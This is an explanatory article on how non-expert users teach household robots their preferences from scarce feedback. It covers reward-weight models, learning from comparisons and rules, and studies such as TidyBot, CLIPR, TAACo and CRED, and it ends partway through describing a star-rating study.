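# How Ordinary Users Teach Household Robots Their Preferences with Very Little Feedback

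## What is a preference, and what does it take to teach one to a robot?

A household robot is a machine that does physical chores in a home, such as carrying, tidying, wiping and folding. A chore can be done in more than one way, and a preference is the way a person wants it done. Two people may both want the table wiped, one firmly and the other gently, and a robot that can wipe only one way will suit only one of them. Most of the people who will have to explain their preferences to robots are lay users, who live with or use the robot but have no training in robotics or programming. Research on how they can do this comes mainly from human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other, and from end-user programming, in which non-programmers write programs or rules for their own use.

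### Skills, facts and preferences

A preference is different from a skill an owner might teach a robot, such as folding a fitted sheet, and from a fact about the home, such as who the blue cup belongs to. The robot may know how to carry the cup and whose it is, and still take a route across the table that the owner dislikes.

Robot makers increasingly supply the skill before the robot reaches the home. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra, a general-purpose model that interprets images and text, to a humanoid robot with a small library of ready-made movements: walking to a spot, picking up, putting down and opening a drawer. The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen, then gathered up the coffee bags and threw out the spoiled cartons, with no training data from that kitchen. The company Figure tested its own humanoid in 30 rented homes around San Francisco, where it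 tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, the robot finished the whole chore in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version not pretrained on records of human behaviour. Figure had trained the robot on the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new.

With a success rate of 56%, the robot still has plenty of skill to acquire, but skill alone won't get the bed made the way a particular owner wants it. Figure counted a bed as made when the pillows and the corners of the duvet reached the top third of the bed and lay flat. That standard is reasonable, but Figure chose it, and some owners want the duvet folded at the foot. The test doesn't measure whether the robot can meet that preference.

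Users can teach a robot facts about their home with very little feedback. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) describes a method for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Such a model treats "my cup" as any cup, so the owner supplies about five photographs of the right one. Software compares these with the cups in view, tints the best match in the camera image, and rewrites "my cup" as, say, "the red cup". The model needs no retraining. Five photographs can be enough because only one cup is right and the robot can identify it by sight.

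*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a limit on how the robot reaches a task's goal, independent of the goal itself. When the instruction is "put the mug on the table", one owner might want the robot to keep clear of a certain part of the table, another might want the handle to face outward, and a third might want a coaster underneath to protect the wood. All three want the mug on the table, but nothing in the room determines which of these preferences an owner has.

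Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models on such cases in simulation, stating the preference in plain words alongside the task. The strongest model, π0.5, completed the task in 97.5% of episodes where the preference concerned the path of the movement and in 100% where it concerned how to perform a particular action, such as turning the handle. Its average scores for satisfying those preferences were only about 24% and 25%. (Each episode is graded 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task gets 0.) A robot can therefore complete a task almost every time and still do poorly at following the owner's stated preference. Where the preference changed which object the robot should use, as with the coaster, π0.5 completed only 19% of episodes.

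Some preferences are also hard to put into words. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what a robot does from how it does it. Its examples of the latter, how hard to press when wiping and how tautly to hold a T-shirt while folding it, are matters of degree. A robot that has learned only the labels "firm" and "gentle" may respond to "a bit more firmly" by wiping at full pressure.

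### A mug, a table and a laptop

Most of the difficulties of teaching a robot a preference appear when it carries a full mug of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) open *Robots That Know What to Ask* with this scene, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) has a version in which the owner calls out, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

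The robot could make the trip in countless ways. Roboticists call each complete course of behaviour, from start to finish, a trajectory, and write it τ. They describe a trajectory by its features, meaning measurable properties that a person may care about. Three will do for the mug: its distance from the laptop, how upright it stays, and the time the trip takes. The preference then becomes a set of weights, one for each feature, and the weighted sum gives the trajectory a score:

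R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + θ₃Φ₃(τ)

Here Φ(τ) is the list of feature values for the trajectory, θ is the list of weights, and R is the reward function. A large positive weight on distance means the owner cares a lot about the laptop, and a negative weight on time means the owner dislikes waiting. The robot can measure Φ itself, so teaching it a preference means helping it estimate θ.

Suppose the robot can take a direct route or a detour, and keeps the mug equally upright on both. A careful owner gives a route 0.1 points for each centimetre between the mug and the laptop at their closest, and takes off 0.5 points for each second it takes. A hurried owner also takes off 0.5 points per second, but gives only 0.02 points per centimetre.

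| Route | Closest distance to laptop | Time | Careful owner's score | Hurried owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 cm | 6 s | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Detour | 40 cm | 9 s | −0.5 | −3.7 |

The careful owner prefers the detour and the hurried owner the direct route, though both agree on every measurement.

A weighted sum simplifies people's preferences. Unless the designer builds a cut-off into the clearance feature, the tenth centimetre between the coffee and the laptop counts as much as the hundredth, though few people would value them equally. A weighted sum also can't represent a concern that none of its features measure, such as the owner's dislike of the arm's noise.

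The robot never sees the weights. It sees what people do, and people are not perfectly consistent. The usual way to connect the two is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose or show what scores higher by their own preferences:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β θ · Φ(τ))

The probability that a person picks a trajectory rises with its score. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so to get actual probabilities, we divide by the total for all the trajectories the person could have picked. The number β sets how strongly the score affects the choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that a person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and that as β grows towards infinity, the person always chooses the best option. For the careful owner, the detour scores 1.5 points higher, so this owner would pick it 57% of the time with β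 at 0.2, 82% with β at 1, and 99% with β at 3.

The robot uses the formula in reverse, observing a choice and working out which weights would have made it likely. Suppose the robot starts by treating the owner as equally likely to be careful or hurried, and the owner then picks the detour. If β is 3, the probability that the owner is careful rises to about 94%. If β is 0.2, it rises only to about 56%. So β in effect measures how reliably a person's choices reveal their preference, and therefore how much the robot should infer from any one choice.

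Setting β wrongly does damage, because a robot that assumes people demonstrate reliably when they do not will infer the wrong weights with great confidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* argues for estimating β from data, so that a robot can ask for comparisons instead if it finds someone's demonstrations unreliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs, lets β vary from one judgement to the next according to how reliable each is likely to be.

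A more basic objection to using a single β is that people are often more reliable about some features than others. Someone guiding a robot arm across the table may concentrate on keeping the mug level and avoiding the clutter, and pay little attention to the distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β. However, β and θ enter the formula only as a product, so a teacher who cares about the laptop but was not attending to it (β near zero) leaves the same evidence as one who does not care about it at all (θ near zero). With demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell these two cases apart.

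Other researchers have replaced the model altogether with ones from behavioural economics that build in known human biases, as Bıyık mentions in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that the noisily rational model, with a well-estimated β, approximates many systematic biases well enough to improve what the robot learns. The model has probably lasted for this reason, and because its errors are understood and it is easy to compute with.

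### Four ways to teach

A lay user can convey a preference in four main ways. In a comparison, the person says which of two robot behaviours is better, as when the owner watches both routes and picks the detour. In a demonstration, the person performs the task for the robot, often by guiding its arm, as when the owner moves the arm so that the mug goes around the laptop. A correction is a push, a remark or an edit that changes what the robot is doing or has just done, as when the owner nudges the arm away from the keyboard. A rule states the wanted behaviour in advance, often as an if-then instruction such as "if the laptop is open, carry drinks round the far side of the table".

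The noisily rational model can treat comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices. Someone who answers a comparison chooses between two trajectories. Someone who demonstrates chooses one trajectory from all those the arm could have followed, and someone who corrects the robot chooses the altered movement over the one already under way. A robot can therefore combine an answer from Monday with a push from Thursday in one estimate of θ. Rules fit this model less neatly. The owner has stated the behaviour outright, so the robot has less to infer, although it must still work out whether a tablet counts as a laptop.

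### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

A robot can behave differently in different homes without having learned a preference. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the risks, distinguishes three terms by who starts the change, how it happens and how far it reaches.

Customisation is a change that the user specifies, usually through settings. For example, the owner moves a slider so that the robot carries drinks slowly, and the setting stays there until someone moves it again. Adaptation is the robot's response to its surroundings, and it doesn't require information about any particular person. A robot that slows down when the table is crowded would do so for anybody. Personalisation requires the robot to infer something about a specific individual and keep it in a record that it updates over time. A robot has personalised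 its behaviour if it concludes from several weeks of nudges that its owner wants hot drinks kept away from electronics, and acts on that the next month.

Andriella and colleagues regard customisation and personalisation as regions on a continuum, and deliberate teaching shows why. When an owner pushes the robot's arm aside, the owner starts the change, as in customisation, but the robot has to infer what the push meant, as in personalisation. Rules lie nearer to customisation. A method's position on the continuum affects how much work the owner has to do and how much control they have. People can see what their settings are, but using them takes time and confidence that many people lack. If the robot infers preferences instead, people don't need a settings menu, but it is harder for them to see what has changed and why.

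### Why feedback is scarce

Teaching takes time and effort from the owner, whatever the channel. Demonstrating is the most demanding, since the person must manage the arm, the mug, the clutter and the laptop at once. Robot models are also trained on more demonstrations than any other form of data. Developers usually fit a general-purpose model to a new task with hundreds of expert demonstrations, as Bıyık points out, but few owners would be willing to give ten.

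Comparisons take less effort but also provide less information. The answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit. Watching both of the mug's routes takes 15 seconds, so a hundred comparisons would take 25 minutes, not counting time to think, and all of them would be about one mug on one table.

In simulations by Li and colleagues, further training on demonstrations that respected the preferences raised π0.5's average satisfaction score across all types of preference from 38% to 82%. Their collection holds an average of more than 100 trajectories per task, which software generated and people reviewed. Even with this much data, the score fell to 28% when the researchers changed the layout of the scene but kept the task and the preference the same.

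A laboratory can pay people for this kind of labour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* paid each of its 12 participants $25 for a one-hour session and told them which preference to teach. A home has no labelling staff, and its owner wants help with a task rather than a training session. Yet similar demonstrations can fit many different reward functions, and the same paper notes that resolving this ambiguity takes more data than is practical to collect from non-experts. Much of what the robot needs must therefore come from its prior, meaning what it assumes about people and tasks before this owner has taught it anything.

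## How can a robot learn from only a few examples?

Suppose an owner has ten objects to put away in two containers, which can be done in 1,024 ways. Once the owner has placed five objects, 32 ways remain, and in 16 of those the sixth object goes in the first container. A robot that began by treating all 1,024 arrangements as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the sixth object from the first five. It can generalise only if it starts by treating some arrangements as more likely than others, for instance those that keep clothes together.

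A few examples are enough only when the robot's prior assumptions already supply most of the answer. Researchers have built such assumptions from other people's preferences, language models, and abstract concepts such as "fragile".

### Other people's preferences

Online shops recommend products by collaborative filtering, which predicts what a customer will like from the choices of customers with similar tastes. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied the method to tidying. They asked 1,284 people online whether they would put two groceries on the same shelf, and counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Each person answered for about 30 of the 179 pairs. The software predicts the missing answers with a formula:

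predicted answer = μ + b(pair) + b(person) + s(pair) · t(person)

Here μ is the average of all the answers. The term b(pair) is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and b(person) is high for people who say yes more readily than others. The last term represents taste, and is calculated by multiplying three numbers that describe the pair by three that describe the person and adding the products. The software works out these numbers from the answers alone. It gave pasta and tomato sauce similar numbers to pancakes and maple syrup, apparently because some people store foods together if they eat them together. If a new owner says yes to the first pair, the robot can expect a yes to the second.

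Once the software has the numbers for the pairs, it needs only four more to describe a new owner: three for taste and one for how readily they say yes. The robot can therefore learn something about all 179 pairs from a dozen answers. After 12 answers, Abdo and colleagues' software predicted 65% of a person's other answers exactly, compared with 50% for a method that predicted the average answer for everyone. Using more than three numbers for taste fitted the known answers better but made predictions worse when the owner had answered only a few questions.

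Abdo and colleagues also had 15 people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, then removed some of the items and had the software put them back. With one item missing, the software chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time, compared with 36% for a version that filled the gaps with average preferences. With ten missing, the error rates were 41% and 54%. With 12 missing, only five items were left to show the owner's taste, and the version based on averages made fewer mistakes.

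Another 15 people tried to complete strangers' shelves in the same way. They misplaced 7% of the items when two were missing and 34% when 12 were. In a trial on a real robot, also with two items to put away and 15 already on the shelves, the software misplaced 18% of the items.

*Learning Task Preferences from Real-World Data* (Chen, 2023) used data from other people to predict the order in which someone prepares food. Seventeen people each made a salad five times and a sandwich five times. Software sorted the salad-making into five groups by the order of the steps, and a model that used a person's group predicted their next step more accurately than a single model for everyone. A robot using this method would need few examples from a new owner, because it only has to work out which group they belong to. But the five groups average between three and four people each, which is too few to tell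 whether the same groups would describe anyone else.

### Turning examples into a written rule

The people who completed strangers' shelves knew what groceries are for, even without a survey to consult. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can supply similar knowledge. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used one to turn a few placements into a general rule. For example, the owner might type that the drawer is for yellow shirts and white socks, and the closet is for black or dark purple shirts. The language model sums this up as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. The robot's software then prompts the model with this rule, but not the original examples, to choose a place for each new object.

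The rule also makes it easier for the robot to recognise objects. An image model labels each object on the floor with one of the categories in the rule, so it needs to distinguish light clothes from dark ones but doesn't need to identify a beige shirt. It labelled 95.5% of objects correctly with these broad categories, compared with 52.3% when it had to choose from the names of all the objects in the tests.

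Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five containers and two example placements per container. Using a version of GPT-3, they varied what the language model had to work with:

| What the language model had | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The examples, with no written rule | 78.5% |
| A rule it had written from the examples | 91.2% |
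| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Using common sense alone, the robot chose reasonable places, but fewer than half were the ones this owner wanted. The examples showed which reasonable arrangement the owner preferred, and turning them into a rule raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points.

In the trials on a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The overhead camera missed 7.5% of the objects, the image model mislabelled 4.5% of those it found, and the robot fumbled 3.8%. The language model always chose the right container for the label it received.

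The written scenarios suited the method, however. In 86 of the 96, the sorting involved general categories such as clothes and toys, which is what a language model would predict. Accuracy was lower, at 85.6%, in scenarios that involved sorting by an attribute such as material. Wu and colleagues also found that the model sometimes just listed the example objects, which doesn't help the robot sort a new one, or merged "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers".

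### A rule that fits every example and is still wrong

Suppose an owner shows the robot where five things from a child's bedroom floor should go. The table lists where the owner wants these and two more objects to go, along with what two rules would predict.

| Object | Owner's wish | Rule A: clothes in the laundry basket, toys in the storage box | Rule B: washable things in the laundry basket, the rest in the storage box |
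|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Socks | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Jumper | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Toy car | Box | Box | Box |
| Wooden blocks | Box | Box | Box |
| Pyjamas (new) | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Cloth rabbit (new) | Basket | **Box** | Basket |

The language model writes rule A from the first five placements. The robot then finds the pyjamas, which were not among the examples, and correctly puts them in the laundry basket. Next it finds the cloth rabbit and puts it in the storage box. This is wrong, because the owner uses the basket for anything that can go in the washing machine.

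Both rules fit all five examples. If the robot considered rule A nine times as likely as rule B before the examples, it should still do so afterwards, because the two rules predicted every placement equally well. Fifty more T-shirts and toy cars wouldn't change the odds. The examples happened to include no soft toys, and small datasets often have chance gaps like this. The prior that people sort by kind of object led to the right prediction for the pyjamas and the wrong one for the rabbit.

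The owner could settle the matter by placing the rabbit once. A sentence from the owner would also work, since people can read and change a written rule.

### What has come since TidyBot

Wu and colleagues' results are from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Researchers have also made the tests harder. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected arrangements of 93 kinds of object from 72 people. Their method, ContextSortLM, allows for objects that have several acceptable places. They found that methods did better when they combined sources of context, such as the owner's past arrangements and what is already on the shelves.

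*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) compared several methods on those 72 people's arrangements. A version of TidyBot that used GPT-4 and was given one past arrangement placed 44% of objects correctly. ContextSortLM placed 59% correctly, and Collin and Ayub's own method placed 61%.

These figures are far below TidyBot's original 91.2%, but the tests differ. Real people's shelves are probably less regular than scenarios researchers invented. The scoring also counts any placement that differs from where the person put the object on one occasion as an error, even if the person would have accepted it.

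Collin and Ayub's method relies mainly on a small model that learns from five past arrangements by the same person. Without a language model or anyone else's data, this small model matched ContextSortLM's 59%. The result is weak evidence that a robot can manage without much prior knowledge, because five complete arrangements contain far more than five placements. The small model also has no built-in knowledge of objects such as mugs, so it has little basis for placing an object that isn't in any of the arrangements. The full method uses a language model when the small model's top two predictions are nearly tied, which happened for 23% of objects.

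Stronger language models have not removed the need for information from the owner. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, reran TidyBot's method on four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They compared it with their own system, CLIPR, which asks the owner up to ten questions, writes rules from the answers, and revises the rules if its choices get unexpectedly worse. The three tests covered ambiguous kitchen requests, misplaced household objects and items to fetch:

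| Test | No information about the owner | TidyBot's method | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Misplaced objects | 28.0% | 35.5% | 47.8% |
| Items to fetch | 30.8% | 31.0% | 67.1% |

On the fetching test, TidyBot's rules were almost no better than knowing nothing about the owner. The test used preference rankings in ten categories, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. TidyBot's method had 11 examples, about one per category, and knowing someone's favourite fizzy drink doesn't reveal their favourite fruit. General knowledge can't supply the missing preferences, but an owner can state a whole ranking in one answer.

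The comparison somewhat favours CLIPR, because CLIPR also received feedback on its choices during the test. The owners were also simulated by a language model that answered from an invented set of preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30. In situations similar to those it had prepared for, CLIPR made 84.0% of kitchen decisions correctly, compared with 69.5% for a method that kept the conversation but wrote no rules. In less familiar situations the two were almost equal, with CLIPR at 87.3% and the other method at 85.3%.

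### Concepts that carry over to new tasks

A robot can't work out from a rule about where clothes go whether its owner wants help drilling a hole. Patel and Chernova (2024) studied broader preferences like this in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*. For each household task, their system, TAACo, predicts whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind the owner to do it, or leave it alone.

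TAACo describes tasks by abstract concepts, so what it learns from one task can apply to another that involves none of the same objects. GPT-4 rates each part of a task (the action, the wider activity, the objects and the locations) from 1 to 10 on how well it fits each concept. The concepts include how fragile an object is, how mundane a chore is, and whether an action could do major damage if done imprecisely. A small neural network, trained only on one person's feedback, then learns which concepts matter to that person. If an owner has kept the robot away from one task because it could do damage, the robot can infer that it shouldn't do any drilling either. Owners can add concepts in their own words.

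To test this, Patel and Chernova interviewed five people aged between 65 and 85 about 74 to 85 tasks each, and asked for their reasons. The five agreed with each other very little, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

After learning from 40 of a person's answers, TAACo predicted 71% of the others correctly. GPT-4 saw the same answers and reasons but did not use the concept ratings, and it got about 61%. A set of if-then rules got 46%. Few of the rules applied to a new task, so most of their correct answers came from defaulting to "do it now". With only ten answers to learn from, TAACo did about as well as GPT-4.

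Without the concepts, TAACo's accuracy fell to 58.5%. When the researchers kept the concepts but stopped training the network to match people's reasons, accuracy was 64.4%. A short explanation from the owner therefore seems worth collecting with each answer. Still, 40 answers with reasons is a lot to ask of an owner, and about half of what each participant gave in the whole interview.

Many of the remaining errors came from the concept ratings. When Patel and Chernova corrected the ratings to match participants' own explanations, accuracy rose to 89%. Some of GPT-4's ratings were wrong, such as one that associated a pot with an open flame. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Other errors reflected differences between people. One participant was particular about cooking and wanted to mix the cake batter personally, while another was happy to let the robot follow the recipe.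 TAACo uses the same ratings for everyone, so it can't capture a disagreement about whether mixing batter is the sort of cooking a person would be particular about. It also couldn't predict that one participant didn't want the robot to touch their pet, because none of the training examples involved a pet.

### Does borrowing work for movement?

To have the robot put an object in a container, the language model only has to name the container. *Set It Up* (2025) adapts TidyBot's method to arranging objects on a table, which requires richer rules because the objects' positions depend on one another. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) applies written rules to movement by translating them into numerical weights that guide the robot around a building.

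Other people's preferences may be a less useful guide to how a robot should move than to how it should arrange shelves. In *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a University of Massachusetts Lowell study reported in March 2026, Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues had people demonstrate a household task to a robot arm, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. The robot repeated the task in different ways until it had an estimate of how the person wanted it to move. The person then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse what it had learned. A first study with ten participants checked the range of movements on offer, and a second had 20 people explore their preferences across several tasks.

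Preferences differed between people and between tasks. In particular, how smoothly people wanted the arm to move depended significantly on the task. The study used only short tasks and a single arm, but its results suggest that an owner's preference for how a robot makes one movement may not hold for the next.

Collaborative filtering can work even when people want different things, as long as their tastes vary in patterns. Abdo and colleagues' participants also disagreed about how to organize shelves, but the software could still predict some people's answers from others'. However, it needed data from about 750 people before it could describe a new owner without losing accuracy. Twenty participants are too few to show whether preferences for movement follow similar patterns.

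Hertel and colleagues did find that people tended to want the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved it themselves. A robot could therefore start by smoothing whatever its owner demonstrates, and use the owner's feedback on each task to decide how much to smooth.

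## What can people convey by comparing two robot behaviours?

A robot could find out how smoothly its owner wants its arm to move by carrying a mug across the table twice, more smoothly one time than the other, and asking which trip the owner preferred. The owner doesn't have to guide the arm or describe the preference in words, but can only compare what they notice about the two trips.

### How one answer changes the robot's belief

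A robot learns from comparisons in a cycle. It shows two trajectories, the person picks one, and the robot updates its belief about the weights. It then uses the new belief to choose the next pair, which should be as informative as possible.

The update follows Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

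Suppose the robot starts with 50% on each of two hypotheses, that the owner cares about the laptop and that the owner cares about speed. It shows the owner the detour around the laptop and the direct route. The detour scores 2 points more than the direct route if the owner cares about the laptop, and 2 points less if the owner cares about speed. With β at 1, the noisily rational model predicts that an owner who cares about the laptop will pick the detour with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. An owner who cares about speed will pick it only 12% of the time. Each choice of the detour therefore multiplies the odds that the owner cares about the laptop by e², or about 7.4, and each choice of the direct route divides them by the same number.

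| Owner's answer | Odds that the owner cares about the laptop | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Detour | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Detour | 54.6 to 1 | 98% |
| Direct route | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

The contradictory third answer cancels out one of the first two, so a single careless answer has limited effect. But the calculation treats every answer as independent evidence. If the owner picked the detour twice because the video hid a near miss with a glass, the second answer repeats the first mistake and shouldn't make the robot more confident.

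Real comparisons also tend to mix several preferences. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot setting a table. In one trajectory, it closes the cupboards as it passes and puts out the snacks before the dishes. In the other, it leaves the cupboards open and puts out the dishes first. An owner who picks the first trajectory may want closed cupboards, or snacks first, or both. The robot could vary one thing at a time, but it would then have to ask more questions. Narcomey and colleagues instead trained a neural network to assign a probability to each explanation, so that later answers can distinguish between them. They tested it only on simulated users.

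### Choosing which pair to show

An answer carries a full bit of information only if the robot considers both answers equally likely and the owner never makes a mistake. In general, the expected information gain from a question is the difference between two kinds of uncertainty, both measured in bits:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty when answering

Before the first question in the example, the robot cannot predict which route the owner will pick, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The owner's 12% error rate accounts for 0.53 bits of that, so the robot gains 0.47 bits from the answer. Once the robot's belief has reached 88%, it can partly predict the answer, and it would gain only 0.21 bits by asking the same question again.

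Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, argued for choosing questions by their information gain. A popular earlier method chose the question that should rule out the most sets of weights, regardless of how hard it was to answer. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and considers any speed up to 10 metres per second. Under the earlier method, it would ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by the earlier method's own measure, no question is better than showing the owner the same trajectory twice. The information gain from that question is zero, because the owner is as uncertain as the robot about which answer to give.

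People who tried both methods reported that information gain led to easier questions. It also requires less data, an improvement Bıyık puts at a factor of ten over the methods of the time. The robot can also use it to stop asking when no remaining question is worth the owner's time. If the robot asks only when it expects to gain more than 0.3 bits, it will ask about the two routes once, but not a second time.

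The robot also needs a varied set of trajectories to choose from. If the laptop sits in a far corner of the table, every sensible route avoids it, so comparing routes can't reveal whether the owner cares about keeping the robot away from it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the robot generate other possible arrangements of the objects. For each arrangement, the robot samples several sets of weights that fit the owner's answers so far, works out the best trajectory for each set, and finds the most informative pair of trajectories.

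Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people from a university campus on a task much like the mug example, in which a robot carries coffee across a cluttered table. Participants saw the routes as arrows drawn over a simulated scene. They answered six questions for each method, then rated how easy it was to choose, from 1 to 7. The table gives median results. A correlation of 1 would mean the robot's scores matched the intended preference perfectly.

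| How the robot generated the pairs | Correlation with the intended preference | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random scenes | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Variations on its current best guess | 0.51 | 5.0 |

The difference in correlation between CRED and random trajectories was not statistically significant in this task, but it was in a second task about delivery routes (0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for random trajectories).

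Six answers carry at most six bits of information, so a correlation of 0.97 is impressive, though the conditions were favourable. The robot started with a list of the only four features that mattered: the length of the route and how much of it passed over fruit, accessories or electronics. All four were easy to see in the pictures. The researchers also told participants to express a preference for keeping the coffee away from electronics.

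### What people overlook

Owners at home have to work out what they want while they watch the robot. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) studied how people do this with 42 participants, whose average age was 23 and most of whom knew little about robotics. Each compared 105 pairs of short videos in which a simulated robot arm moved a can from one table to another.

Half the participants used an ordinary interface, with the two videos side by side. The other half used FARPLS, which also links to key moments such as collisions and charts the feature on which each trajectory is most unusual. It starts with pairs that differ clearly, and suggests a break when someone answers inconsistently.

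Afterwards, the researchers asked the 21 people who had used the ordinary interface which of 11 features they had noticed. Eighteen overlooked the robot's power use, 14 the force it applied, and eight the angle between the gripper and the can. Six or seven overlooked each of several more obvious features, including speed and total time, and nobody overlooked collisions.

Power and force can't be seen in a video, so those two results are weak evidence of how carefully people watched. The gripper's angle is visible, but about two in five people still missed it. Lyu and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 other people and found that they would have considered power and force if they had known about them. So people may care about a feature they overlook, and a robot that learns only from their choices may infer that its owner doesn't mind how hard it presses on things.

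To measure consistency, the researchers showed each person ten of the pairs a second time. People using the ordinary interface gave the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 89% for those using FARPLS, a statistically significant difference. The worked example also predicts 79%, because someone who picks the option they prefer 88% of the time will give the same answer twice in 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of cases. By the same reasoning, 89% agreement corresponds to picking the preferred option about 94% of the time. These are rough equivalents, since some pairs are harder than others and people may remember their earlier answers.

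The ordinary group was less consistent than the FARPLS group but not significantly less confident, with average confidence of 4.81 out of 7 compared with 5.29. With only 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that asking owners how sure they are is a poor way to detect unreliable answers. Repeating a few questions is a better check, but it can miss an owner who never notices the gripper's angle, because that person can still give the same answer each time.

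People may also judge behaviour by qualities that the robot's reward function doesn't include. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of robot behaviour, with each clip's score under the task's official reward function displayed above it. In some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. If the owner wants graceful movement, those answers are correct, but a robot with no feature for grace will attribute them to something else.

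People's preferences can also depend on how they view the robot. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) found that people's preferences between the same two robot routes could change when they switched between virtual reality and a flat screen. An owner who approves of a route on a phone may therefore feel differently when the robot drives past. Earlier research found that people react similarly to videos and real robots when the task is simple, so the problem may be smaller for a robot putting cans away than for one moving around people.

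### Equal, slightly better or much better

A plain choice doesn't show how strongly the owner prefers one option. In the first section's example, the detour keeps the mug 30 centimetres further from the laptop and takes three seconds longer. An owner who picks the detour shows only that the extra distance matters more to them than the three seconds.

If the owner can also answer "about equal", the robot learns from that answer that 30 centimetres is worth roughly three seconds, which nearly fixes the ratio between the two weights. Bıyık reports that adding this option made learning more efficient and easier for users. People also don't have to guess when they see no difference.

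A slider goes further by letting people show how much better one option is. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, includes it among several richer forms of comparison, along with ranking a set of trajectories and picking the best of many. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, give the details. The slider runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other, with 0 meaning no preference. Apart from random error, the model assumes that people set it as follows, stopping at the ends:

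slider position = difference in score / (α × largest possible difference in score)

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily a person uses the ends of the slider. Suppose two owners score the detour 1.5 points higher, and the largest difference between any two routes is 6 points. An owner with an α of 1 moves the slider to 0.25, while one with an α of 0.5 moves it to 0.5. The owners have the same preference but express it differently, so the robot has to estimate α along with the weights.

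People can use a slider to show how strongly they prefer one behaviour over another. Wilde and colleagues proved that if people answered without error, the robot's worst-case error would be no larger with a slider than with plain choices on the same questions. Their two user studies, in which a robot served drinks, suggest that the slider improves learning in practice. But the method has to assume that a person means the same thing by "quite a lot better" on the tenth question as on the first.

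*Interactive Robot Task Learning*, a Bielefeld University study by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that people use a scale so consistently, although it tested star ratings rather than sliders. Thirty people with little experience of robots taught a humanoid robot called Pepper to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other half watched two attempts at a time and picked the better one. Teaching ended after five successful catches in a row or after 80 attempts.

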